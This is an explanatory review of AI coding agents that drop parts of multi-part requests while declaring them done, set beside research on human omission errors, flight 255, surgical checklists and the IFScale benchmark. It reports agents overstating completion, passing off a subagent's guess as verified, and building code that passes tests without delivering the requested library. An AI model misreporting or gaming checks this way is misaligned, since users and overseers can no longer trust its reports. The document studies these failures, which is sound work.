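# Dropped requirements in multi-part agent tasks declared complete

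## What a dropped requirement is and how it is measured

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and reads the results until it decides to stop. People now give agents requests with many parts and leave them to work for hours. A common failure is that the agent does some of the parts, leaves others untouched and reports that everything is finished. The untouched parts are dropped requirements. Much of the research concerns software, where agents are heavily used and their changes are comparatively easy to check afterwards.

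Suppose a developer asks an agent to rename a setting from `timeout` to `request_timeout` throughout a code repository. The old name should keep working as an alias so that existing configuration files do not break. The developer also wants updated documentation, a migration note for users, and tests for the new behaviour. The signatures of public functions (their names and arguments) must not change. The agent renames the setting in the main module, runs the existing tests, sees them pass and writes, "I renamed the setting and all tests pass. Done."

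The developer's message is a compound request because it contains several requirements. A requirement is one separately checkable thing that a request asks for. It may be an action (write the migration note), a property of the result (the alias works) or a prohibition (leave the signatures alone). The agent's closing message is its completion report. An omission is a requirement on which the agent did no work. The four omissions in this run are the alias, the documentation, the note and the new tests.

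The other two requirements are harder to classify. The agent applied the rename in only one module, which is a failed attempt if the rename counts as one requirement but mostly omissions if each module counts separately. Neither count is the correct one, so two studies that divide requests into requirements differently can report different numbers for the same behaviour. The prohibition is hard to score because an agent that does nothing keeps it perfectly. When an agent forgets a prohibition, the result is a forbidden change, which nobody will find by looking for missing work.

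### How a run ends

A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and stopping rule. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. If the model replies with a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model replies with a message to the user and no tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the user. This stopping rule does not depend on whether the agent has done what the user asked. In the invented run, the loop would also have ended if the agent had written "Done" after its first edit or asked a question.

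Some scaffolds add a second signal. GitHub's *The agent loop*, part of the documentation for its Copilot command-line agent, distinguishes an event that fires whenever the loop stops from a "task complete" event that fires only if the model explicitly declares the task fulfilled. In the unattended "autopilot" mode, if the loop stops without this declaration, the model automatically receives a message telling it to finish any remaining steps. This catches an agent that stops partway, but it helps little when the agent wrongly judges the work finished, because the model makes the declaration itself and, according to GitHub, the scaffold makes no hidden calls to check completion.

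Something other than the agent can also end a run. Anthropic documents a turn limit for its agent software that stops a run with an error and no closing message. Such a run may leave much of the work undone, but the user hasn't been told that it is complete. False reports of completion become a problem when the agent is the sole judge of its own work. Hinshelwood (2026), in *AI Agents Lie About Being Done*, gives this explanation for a run in which an agent reported every task complete with half the tests missing.

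### Passing tests and confident reports

A test can only catch problems in what it exercises. In the example, the existing tests cover the main module but never load a configuration file with the old name, so they pass whether or not the alias exists. Ordinary test suites also don't check the documentation.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. One task called for a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent updated a form component and the server code, the build passed, and the agent reported that all changes were in place. But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used plain text boxes. Another task required the same indexes on newly created, rebuilt and recovered database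 tables. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But for tables that already had a composite key, the code returned before the step that ensures the indexes exist.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) report a much larger gap between the test score and what was requested. They asked two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an existing data table as a reusable library in another programming framework. A suite of 222 tests checked the result through a demonstration application that was supposed to use the library. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve other runs, the agents could run the suite and see which tests passed by name, but couldn't see the test code. They ran the suite in eleven of these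 runs, and all eleven scored 221 or 222.

In seven of those eleven, however, the demonstration application contained its own working copy of at least one major function, such as sorting or column resizing, while the library's version was unused or missing. When Ma and colleagues replaced the unused library code with empty functions, the scores did not change. One agent reported that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing and that 222 tests had passed, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library directory. These results cover one task and two agents, so the rate of seven in eleven may not hold for other tasks or agents. But even one such run shows that an agent can get a near-perfect score without building what was requested.

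The wording of the completion report is not much better as evidence. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 reports from SWE-chat and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims, drawn from cases where a user had objected and the agent had conceded, the most common problem (110 claims) was overstated completeness, meaning the agent claimed to have covered a whole collection or implementation when an identifiable part was missing. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which also draws on SWE-chat, found severe overselling of success in only 1.8% of sessions. Neither percentage is a rate of dropped requirements, and much of the gap between them probably comes from different definitions. Yang and colleagues count any unfaithful claim, including a miscounted list of files, while the 1.8% covers only severe cases.

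Asking an agent to confirm each item does not reliably show that the task is complete either. In one of the some 20,000 sessions studied in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer told the agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent answered that ten out of ten items were in place, and the developer's next message was an error about a missing database column.

### How a requirement goes missing

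After the invented run, the repository shows that the alias is missing but not why. Finding out why requires the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps.

The agent may never have extracted the requirement from the request. For example, it may plan to rename a setting but leave the migration note out of the plan. Or it may take up the requirement and then forget it during the work. This is more likely in long runs, because the prompt grows with every tool call. Bolin describes how Codex, once the conversation passes a certain length, replaces it with a shorter version and continues from that.

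Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case of forgetting. During a three-day session, a user asked the agent to test a billing change by running a live scan and then checking the arithmetic in the scan's billing output. The agent listed the scan as outstanding several times, and twice named the billing output as the thing to capture. It then worked through expired credentials, recurring server errors, broken builds and orphaned scans. When a scan finally finished, the agent reported "Done", described the scan as successful and asked whether the user needed anything else. It had not looked at the billing output, which was the reason for running the scan, and the user had to ask again. The agent had earlier put the requirement in its own words, so it had not missed it on first reading. Anthropic picked the case from problems that staff had flagged by hand across about 5,600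 sessions, so it does not show how often this kind of forgetting happens.

A requirement can also disappear between agents. In many systems, an orchestrator splits up a task and gives each piece to a subagent. If the orchestrator delegates the rename but leaves out the sentence about public signatures, the subagent may do everything it was told and still violate the request. Information gets lost on the way back too. In another of Anthropic's cases, a subagent could not establish which model had produced a set of transcripts, and returned a guess with a caveat. The main agent passed on the guess, which was wrong, as something it had verified itself.

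An agent may also knowingly weaken a requirement. It considers building the alias, decides that a line in the documentation advising users to edit their files is good enough, and writes that instead. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) calls this specification satisficing. Finally, the agent may attempt the requirement and get it wrong, for instance by building an alias that accepts the old name but ignores its value.

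A requirement counts as an omission if the agent never extracted it, forgot it or lost it in a handoff, and no other agent picked it up. A failed attempt is not an omission. A weakened requirement usually is not one either, because the agent worked on it but settled for a weaker version, though some cases are borderline. In another example from Anthropic, an agent was asked to add an indicator of the dictation language to the Claude app. It built the indicator for the main chat but deliberately skipped the Claude Code screen, assuming without checking that this screen had no language to show. This is a deliberate omission because the agent did no work on that screen, although it did mention the exclusion in its report.

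The share of failures that are omissions seems to depend on the type of work. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents build whole projects from requirements documents, and identified omitted requirements and poor self-checking as the main bottleneck, ahead of incorrect code. *LoLBench* (2026) tests changes to large existing systems. Incorrect edits were the bigger editing problem for 22 of its 28 agents, and omitted edits were the bigger problem for the other six. These results conflict less than they appear to, because *LoLBench* scores planning separately, and a plan that doesn't cover the request will also produce omissions.

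The right remedy depends on how the requirement was dropped. A todo list can help an agent that might forget an item, but not one that never took the item from the request, because the item won't be on the list.

### How researchers count omissions

The most direct method is a program that inspects the result. In the example, a script could search the repository for the old name, load a configuration file that uses it, and compare the function signatures before and after. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript, where an agent may write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. Program checks are easy to run and repeat, but brittle. A script that looks for the word "migration" in the change log will reject a good note headed "Upgrading" and accept a "Migration" heading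 with nothing under it.

Hidden tests are program checks that the agent cannot read. They work well for checking behaviour, but writing them requires some knowledge of how the code is organised, and an agent building from scratch may organise it differently. Zeng and colleagues therefore have a second agent adapt the original project's tests to the new code, with technical restrictions that stop it from changing the code itself. Hidden tests still miss whatever their writers did not think to test, so METR's *Research Update* (2025) supplements test scores with a manual review for missing functionality, missing documentation and inadequate tests. A test of the alias also fails in the same way whether the alias is broken or absent, so a raw failure count does not separate omissions from bad attempts.

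When a requirement is hard to check with a script, researchers use a judge model, a language model that reads the work and marks each item on a checklist. *OctoBench* (2026) generates a checklist of yes-or-no items for each task from all the instructions the agent receives, including the system prompt, the user's message and the policy files in the repository. Zeng and colleagues give the judge the code, the test results and the requirements document, and have it mark each requirement as implemented or not three times. They count a requirement as implemented only if the judge marks it so all three times. Requirements with split verdicts stay in the total, so inconsistent judging lowers the agent's score.

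A judge cannot mark an item that is not on its checklist. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists partial completion as a typical error, in which the agent has met some of the requirements and the judge overlooks the rest. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five judge models could tell false success from real success in simulated customer-service runs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no setup scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. In a second benchmark, where agents operate apps through programmed calls, the judges took long sequences of calls as a sign of completion, whether or not any call had changed anything.

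Newer judges with a narrower task do better. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a completion report into claims and compares each with the trajectory. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, against 60% when the same model was simply asked to find them, and it raised fewer false alarms. But a detector of this kind checks only what the agent wrote. "I renamed the setting and all tests pass" contains no claim about the migration note. Only the word "Done" implies that the note was completed, and a more careful report could leave that word out. Finding the omission therefore requires starting from the request and checking whether each part was done.

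Once each requirement has a verdict, there are two common ways to combine the verdicts. The per-requirement rate is the share of individual requirements that the agent met. The all-requirements rate is the share of tasks in which it met every one. Zeng and colleagues mainly use the per-requirement rate, and their best agents in late 2025 reached about half. Anthropic's guide allows either a combined score with a passing threshold or a rule that every check must pass. An agent that drops one small item from every long request will have a high per-requirement rate and an all-requirements rate of zero. How well one rate predicts the other depends on how many requirements each task has and whether misses cluster. The all-requirements rate is the relevant one for a developer who reads "Done" and merges the change without looking.

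## Omission errors in human work: last steps, interruptions and checklists

Psychologists and accident investigators have studied dropped steps in human work for decades. Like an agent, a person may leave a step out of the plan or forget it along the way, and may then miss the omission when checking. Most of this research concerns people who know the procedure and usually get it right, so ignorance doesn't explain their omissions.

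### The step after the goal

A post-completion error is the omission of a final step after the main goal of a task has been met. For example, someone takes their photocopies but leaves the original in the copier, or buys a drink from a vending machine and forgets the change. People make these errors infrequently, which makes them hard to study in a laboratory.

Byrne and Bovair (1997) used a computer game that provokes post-completion errors in *A Working Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*. Li, Blandford and colleagues (2008) describe the game and its results in *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors*. Players follow a fixed procedure to destroy enemy ships. They switch on a tracker before firing and must switch it off once the ship is gone. Destroying the ship is the goal, so leaving the tracker on afterwards is a post-completion error. In a first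 experiment, with no extra demand on memory, players made this error on 13 of 140 opportunities, or 9.3%.

Byrne and Bovair then had some players recall letters while they played, and measured each player's working memory capacity, roughly how much a person can hold in mind at once. High-capacity players without the letter task made the error about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for low-capacity players with the letter task. The other two groups, high capacity with letters and low capacity without, did not differ significantly from each other.

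*Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection* (Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann, 2015) summarises their explanation, which treats the task as a hierarchy of goals. The main goal passes activation (roughly, how readily something comes to mind) to subgoals, which pass it to individual steps. A subgoal stays available only while its activation is above a threshold. Destroying the ship satisfies the main goal, which then stops passing activation to the remaining step. A player with memory to spare can keep "switch off the tracker" in mind long enough to do it. If the player is also holding letters in memory, the subgoal may drop below the threshold, and then nothing prompts the last step.

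Two later studies with the same game tested remedies. Chung and Byrne (2008) found that a visual cue appearing just before the last step eliminated the error, while a static cue that appeared earlier had no reliable effect. Byrne and Davis (2006) tried praise, reports of poor performance and retraining. Errors fell with practice in every condition, and none of these measures did better than practice alone. A redesign that moved the tracker step to before the end of the task did eliminate the error. Many cash machines use the same fix, so customers no longer have to collect their card after the money.

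### Predicting which step people will leave out

The psychologist James Reason argued that it is possible to identify the vulnerable steps in advance. Reason (2002), in *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, proposes breaking a task into separate steps, looking for features in each that make an omission likely, and placing reminders where the risk is greatest. A step is easy to omit if it:

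- puts a heavy load on memory
- has no cue from the step before it
- repeats or closely resembles an earlier step
- comes after the main goal
- involves something hidden from view
- follows an unexpected interruption
- departs from a habitual routine.

Removing the last original from a photocopier has several of these features. When someone copies a stack of pages, having to put in the next page reminds them to take out the one before, but no page follows the last one. By then the copies are in hand, the original is out of sight, and the person is turning their attention to what the copies are for. Reason had 95 people rate 15 possible omissions in photocopying, and they rated this one the most common, as he had predicted. Ratings are weaker evidence than observed errors, but the laboratory results agree with them.

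Reason also gives five criteria for a good reminder. It should attract attention at the critical moment, sit close in time and place to the step, make clear when and where to act, state what to do, and let the user count off the steps. Reason asked 147 undergraduates how they remembered things they had to do, and ten academic psychologists judged how well each method met the criteria. Sticky notes, diary entries and lists were the most common methods, but the survey didn't test whether they worked. Chung and Byrne tested cues more directly, and their results support the criterion about timing.

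A cockpit alarm described by Nowinski et al. (2003) meets most of the criteria. If pilots have forgotten to lower the landing gear, the alarm calls out "Gear, Gear" as they near the ground. It is hard to miss and refers to one specific action. Without a cue like this, people have to rely on memory, and trying harder does not seem to help much. In experiments by Einstein (2003), busy or interrupted participants forgot what they had intended to do, even over brief delays. Neither rehearsing the intention nor tying it to a specific plan reduced the forgetting.

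### What a short interruption does

Li and colleagues tested whether the timing of an interruption matters. Participants ran a simulated doughnut machine with five compartments, which they had to use in a fixed order, activating each one before entering any settings. They then started the machine, read a report of how many doughnuts it had made, and cleaned it. Cleaning was the post-completion step, and a signal to fetch the next order from another computer gave them a reason to skip it. On some orders, 75 seconds of mental arithmetic interrupted the work, either directly before cleaning or earlier.

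The table gives the mean error rates. In the first experiment (31 participants analysed), every order required cleaning. In the second (34 participants), only one order in three required it, and participants saw a notice of this at the start of the order.

| Error | Interruption directly before the step | Interruption earlier | No interruption beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning omitted, always required | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
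| Wrong compartment next (first experiment) | 22.6% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Compartment not activated (first experiment) | 3.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Cleaning omitted, required one time in three | 41.2% | 17.6% | 23.5% |

An interruption directly before cleaning more than tripled the omissions in the first experiment, while an earlier one made no difference. Li and colleagues explain this by assuming that each step cues the next. After an early interruption, the participant resumes the sequence and the step before cleaning still cues it, but an interruption between those two steps disrupts the cue.

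This did not hold for every kind of step. Participants who forgot to activate a compartment usually had the right compartment in mind, and interruptions did not make this error more likely. The machine required activation, but the step had little to do with making doughnuts, so people may have to recall it deliberately.

The second experiment more closely resembles a compound request with a condition. When an order required cleaning the machine at the end, participants learned this at the start. Researchers have since tried this design on language models. Even without an interruption, people forgot to clean the machine 23.5% of the time. They also cleaned it on 45 of the 408 orders that did not require it.

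Even an interruption of a few seconds can make people lose their place. Li (2006) found no reliable difference in post-completion errors between interruptions of 45 and 15 seconds. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a task with seven steps in the order of the letters in UNRAVEL. Each step called for a simple choice about a pair of characters on a screen. At U, for example, the student pressed one key for underlined and another for italic. After L the sequence began again at U. Nothing on the screen showed which step was due, so the students had to remember their place. About every six steps, they were interrupted and had to type either four characters or two before carrying on.

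Interruptions that required typing four characters lasted 4.4 seconds on average. On the next step, the students chose the wrong place in the sequence 5.8% of the time, against 1.8% on later steps. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds, about as long as a normal step, and the error rates were 4.3% on the next step and 2.0% on later ones. Only the first step after an interruption was affected. Interruptions did not make students more likely to press the wrong key for the step they had chosen, so they seem to have lost their place rather than their general concentration. They also resumed almost as quickly as usual, taking 3.04 seconds instead of 2.73 after the longer interruptions and showing no detectable slowing after the shorter ones.

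These percentages include repeated steps as well as skipped ones, so they are not omission rates. Skipping was more common during uninterrupted work, but after the longer interruptions students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one. Unlike with the photocopier, errors were more frequent in the middle of the word than at either end. The last step has no special disadvantage in a cycle with no final goal. Tamborello and colleagues argue that the same memory mechanism produces skips of this kind and post-completion errors, and that post-completion steps differ only in being functionally isolated from the rest of the task.

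### Northwest Airlines flight 255

On 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines jet took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted. These movable wing panels provide extra lift at low speed. The plane barely climbed, hit a light pole and crashed, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. With the slats alone extended, it would have cleared the pole by 500 feet.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) found that the crew never ran the taxi checklist. The first item was the flaps, and both pilots had to check the flap indicator and state the setting aloud. Later items covered the trim, the thrust and airspeed settings, the instruments and the flight controls. The crew had done some of this work earlier, when they received the plane's final weight. They had also entered the intended flap setting into a cockpit computer, so they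 had noted the flap requirement but had not carried it out.

The first officer normally extended the flaps without being told, once the plane had left the ramp. At that point on this flight, he was listening to a recorded airport bulletin and writing it down. He then had to look up whether the plane was light enough for a newly assigned runway. The captain missed a turn, and the crew spent almost two minutes on matters unrelated to the checklist. By then the plane was in a part of the airport where they would normally have finished the checklist. The NTSB believed that both pilots thought they had finished it, but it could not determine conclusively why the first officer left the flaps up.

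The taxi checklist also had a weak trigger. The closing of the cabin door prompts the checklist before engine start, and arrival at the runway prompts the one before takeoff, but a crew can run the taxi checklist at any point during the taxi. To address this, Northwest's rules had the captain call for each list and the first officer ask about it if the call was late. On this flight, the first officer had been starting the lists himself and the captain went along with it, so nobody prompted the first officer when he became distracted.

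Several later chances to catch the omission failed:

- Until December 1986, the flaps had also been on the checklist before takeoff. The airline had put them on both lists as a temporary measure while it moved the item, and then removed the second check.
- The printed card looked the same whether or not the crew had completed a list.
- At the start of the takeoff run, the automatic throttle would not engage, because the crew had missed another item on the taxi checklist. They corrected that setting within seconds and carried on.
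- An alarm should have warned them about the flaps, but it had no electrical power, for reasons that the NTSB could not determine. The alarm unit's failure light did not detect a loss of incoming power, so it gave no warning either.

The dead alarm may also have strengthened the crew's belief that the flaps were set, because they expected it to sound if anything was wrong. Other Northwest pilots told investigators that they sometimes advanced the throttles during taxi and took silence to mean that the plane was ready, but a broken alarm would be silent whether or not it was. The NTSB found no indication that the crew of flight 255 had relied on the alarm in this way.

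### Reading a checklist without checking

The same crew did run a checklist before starting the engines, but the cockpit recording shows how cursory parts of it were. One item required both pilots to inspect the circuit breakers, including the one that probably cut power to the alarm, and they finished it in about two seconds. At the end of the list, the first officer answered for three switches that were the captain's responsibility and announced that the checklist was complete. The captain confirmed the switches three seconds later. A more careful inspection might still have missed the problem, because the breaker could have opened afterwards.

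At the public hearing, a professor who studied cockpit automation testified that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist, and the NTSB asked for some. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1990) examined how airline crews used their lists. They found pilots working from memory, running several items together, and giving the expected answer without looking at the control. A pilot who has seen a switch in the right position on thousands of flights tends to see it there even when it isn't. Degani and Wiener recommended that pilots answer with the actual setting, such as "flaps 11", instead of "checked" or "set", and that critical items go near the top of the list, where crews are more likely to complete them before an interruption. Putting critical items first would not have saved flight 255, because the crew never started the list, which already had the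 flaps at the top.

Even when a crew runs the checklist, it can miss an omitted step. Dismukes (2007) discusses five accidents in which highly experienced pilots forgot a simple step they had performed thousands of times. In each case the other pilot did not notice, and running the associated checklist did not reveal the omission. A NASA psychologist testified at the flight 255 hearing that, in simulator studies, crews who read out each item and waited for the answer tended to make fewer errors. This correlation may not be causal, since disciplined crews may differ in other ways.

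### The surgical checklist

Larger studies of checklists in surgery have had conflicting results. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams went through it before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The study compared 3,733 patients treated before the change with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications in hospital fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients who received all six of the safety measures tracked in the study rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so even with the checklist, more than four in ten patients missed at least one measure.

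*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) studied 101 hospitals after the province had pushed for general adoption. It compared administrative records of 109,341 procedures from the three months before each hospital introduced a checklist with records of 106,370 procedures from the three months after. Adjusted for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so a modest benefit is possible, but one as large as Haynes and colleagues found is very unlikely.

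One explanation is that the earlier study overstated the effect. It had no control group, and the hospitals may have improved for other reasons, such as the attention that came with taking part. The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, but it was far larger and covered routine practice. Ontario's death rate was lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape offered another explanation, that the hospitals had probably not really used the checklist. They reported very high compliance, but teams ordered to complete a form can tick the boxes without having the conversations the form calls for. This fits what Degani and Wiener saw in cockpits. The Ontario data cannot show whether he was right, because they contain the hospitals' own reports of compliance and no observations of what teams did.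 Both explanations are probably partly right. In either case, a record of completed checklists is poor evidence that people performed the checks.

### Predictions

Researchers can test predictions from these findings on agents as well as people. The predictions may well fail for agents, which can reread a request at every step as long as it stays in the prompt. They are also of little use for requirements that someone deliberately weakens, because they concern forgotten steps and careless checks.

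The evidence on the number of requirements is thin. Neither Li and colleagues nor Altmann and colleagues varied the number of steps. Byrne and Bovair's account implies that memory load matters more than the number of steps. If so, adding an unrelated memory task should increase omissions even when the number of steps stays the same, while adding steps that each cue the next should barely change the omission rate per step. If that rate rose steeply with length even in a well-cued sequence, it would be evidence against their account.

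Agents should omit a requirement more often when it comes after the main result than when it comes before, and this should matter more than its place in the written list. A test could vary when the requirement is carried out while keeping its place in the list fixed. In the example of the renamed setting, the agent would write the migration note either before or after it gets the tests to pass. If place in the list is what matters, omissions should be equally common in both cases.

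Errors should also cluster at the first step after an interruption, and the interruption's timing should matter much more than its length. An experimenter could test this by interrupting people for the same length of time at different points in a task, provided that repeated and skipped steps are counted separately.

The timing of a reminder should matter more than its wording. The same sentence should prevent more omissions if it appears just before the step is due than if it appears at the start of the task, and general appeals to be thorough should add little. A list that requires the observed value for each item should also catch more omissions than one that requires only a tick, but neither list will help if nothing triggers its use.

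## The IFScale test: how many listed instructions a model keeps, and which it drops

The experiments with the doughnut machine and the letter sequence kept the number of steps fixed, but with a language model, a researcher can make the list longer. In July 2025, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues did so with a test called IFScale, described in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked models to write a business report containing up to 500 specific words, and counted the missing ones. The best model left out almost a third of the 500-word list. By May 2026, leading models could include all 500.

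### How the test works

Jaroslawicz and colleagues took the words for IFScale from the annual reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They removed near-synonyms and variants of the same word, then kept the 500 that a small language model was least likely to produce. Each word became one instruction, such as "Include the exact word 'strategy'".

The researchers tested 20 models from seven providers on lists of 10 to 500 words, in steps of 10. They ran each model five times at each length, with different random seeds, for a total of 250 reports per model. If a model refused, produced a bare list of words or wrote a response that a judge model rated incoherent, they sent the prompt again. Without this rule, a model could have scored perfectly by copying out the list.

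A pattern-matching program then searched each report for the exact words. It counted an omission if a word was absent and a modification if the report contained only a related form, such as "strategic" instead of "strategy". This is close to the difference between a requirement an agent never worked on and one it attempted and got wrong.

The models did not have to state whether they had included everything. IFScale therefore measures dropped requirements but not false completion reports.

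### Three shapes of decline

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the longest list, including 68.9% of the 500 words (the paper's abstract gives 68%). Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguish three ways accuracy fell as the list grew. For each, the table shows two models and the percentage of words they included.

| Model | Shape | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Threshold | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 | 84.8 | 68.9 |
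| o3 (high effort) | Threshold | 100 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Linear | 98.0 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 74.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Linear | 100 | 99.6 | 94.8 | 72.9 | 52.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Exponential | 98.0 | 78.0 | 43.4 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Exponential | 100 | 54.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 | 6.7 |

In threshold decline, accuracy stays nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then falls. In linear decline, it falls fairly steadily, and in exponential decline, it drops quickly and levels off at a low floor. The distinction between threshold and linear decline is not sharp, since GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also lost very little accuracy before 100 words.

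Claude 3.5 Haiku's exponential curve is almost flat when the percentages are converted into numbers of words. It included about 39 words from a list of 50, 43 from 100, 42 from 250 and 43 from 500. Its response time hardly changed either, so it was probably writing a report of its usual length and fitting in as many of the listed words as it could. Gemini 2.5 Pro included about 98 words from a list of 100 and 344 from a list of 500.

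Some models also seem to have put less work into the longest lists. At medium effort, o4-mini took an average of 436 seconds with 250 words and included 86.8% of them. With 500 words, it took 29 seconds and included 34.4%. Response time is only a rough measure of effort, but a drop this large suggests that the model did less work on the longer list and did not just overlook more words. At high effort, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the 500-word list, so including every keyword would have required one about every three tokens. IFScale scores only the finished report, so it cannot show whether a model lost track of an instruction or did less work and wrote a short report.

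The averages don't show how widely scores can vary between runs. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 27.7% with 500 required words, but the standard deviation across its five runs was 40.4 percentage points. A user of such a model could get a report with nearly all the required words in one run and almost none in the next.

### More omissions than altered words

With short lists, many models omitted listed words about as often as they modified them (used them in another form). As the lists grew, omissions became more common than modifications. GPT-4.1 made one omission per modification with 50 words, 1.86 with 100 and 5.35 with 500. For Llama 4 Scout, the ratio reached 34.88 to 1. It missed about 467 of the 500 words, so it omitted roughly 454 and modified 13.

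The strongest models' errors were also mostly omitted words, but by a smaller margin. At 500 words, the ratio of omissions to other errors was 6.27 for o3 at high effort and 6.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A longer list therefore changes the kinds of errors models make as well as the number.

### Which words the models dropped

A primacy effect is a tendency to follow instructions early in a list more often than later ones. To measure it, Jaroslawicz and colleagues divide the error rate in the last third of the list by the error rate in the first third. In a list of 150 words, each third has 50. If a report omits 5 words from the first third and 15 from the last, the error rates are 10% and 30%, and the primacy ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 means the two error rates are equal, and a ratio below 1 means the error rate is higher in the first third.

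Jaroslawicz and colleagues found almost no preference for early words in short lists. The ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 words and then fell, with most models between 1.0 and 1.5 at 300 words or more. They suggest that a model under moderate load follows early instructions more reliably than later ones, while an overloaded model fails throughout the list. If so, putting important instructions first would help most in medium-length lists.

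Part of this pattern comes from how the ratio is calculated. When a model makes few errors, the ratio is erratic. At 100 words the ratios ran from 0 to 3.37, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratio of 0.17 is based on about eight missed words in five reports. When a model makes many errors, the ratio cannot rise much. If a model misses 80% of the first third, the ratio cannot exceed 1.25, even if it misses every word in the last third. A gap of 20 percentage points gives a ratio of 3 when the error rates are 10% and 30%, but only 1.33 when they are 60% and 80%. The fall at extreme lengths is therefore weak evidence that models stop favouring early items.

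The preference for early words is itself better supported. Some models ran at more than one reasoning setting, giving 23 sets of results. The ratio was above 1 in 21 of them at 250 words and in all 23 at 500 words, where it ranged from 1.04 to 1.78. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ratio at 500 words, although it made the fewest errors.

### Evidence for and against an effect of position

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested five open models on 538 queries with up to ten instructions each, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. The researchers shuffled the order and found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position and whether the models followed it. This does not directly contradict IFScale, which also found little bias in lists of ten. But even the best model followed only 66% of instructions when there were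 ten, so difficulty alone evidently doesn't produce a primacy effect.

An earlier keyword test found that models differ in whether they favour early or late items. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, gave models 3 to 20 words in shuffled order and asked for text containing them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the larger of two Llama 2 models favoured early words, while the smaller one favoured late words. The paper also lists Llama 3 8B among the models that favour late words, but describes its coverage as falling from the first position to the last, so that result is unclear. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, used up to 20 requirements for marketing emails, memos and similar texts, and balanced the positions in which each requirement appeared. They also found that some models favoured early items and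 others late ones.

*Order Matters* (2025) varied how closely a list of requirements followed a hard-to-easy order, and models generally did best when the hard ones came first. In an unshuffled list, a position effect may therefore reflect which requirements the writer happened to put first.

The most careful measurement of position covers a single older model, GPT-4o mini. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave it meaningless sequences of words and up to 256 rules for replacing one word with another. A program checked 642,430 replacements. Because the rules were in random order, Kutomanov could estimate the effect of a rule's position separately from that of the list's length. The model followed the first eight rules about equally well. For rules 65 to 128, the odds of a correct replacement were about a third of those for the first rule. It followed the last rules least well, even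 though they were closest to the text.

How often the model had to apply a rule mattered more than position or the number of rules. Given eight rules and a text made up of only eight different words, so that every word needed replacing, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right. With eight rules and 64 different words, it got nearly all of them right, even though the text was longer.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) detected no effect of an instruction's position in 1,650 sessions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The agent reads a configuration file of standing instructions at the start of each session. McMillan used a 250-line file and put the tested instruction, to begin every new or changed function with a particular comment, at one of five places in it. The design had a 99% chance of detecting a shift of 10 percentage points,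 so a large effect is unlikely, but the data do not rule out a small one.

Left-to-right processing may explain why primacy effects occur. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained small models to recall lists. A model that processed the list strictly from left to right showed a strong primacy effect, while one that could read it in both directions did not. The paper also links the preference for recent items to the demands of the training data. If both influences operate in large models, their balance could differ between models, which would fit the conflicting results.

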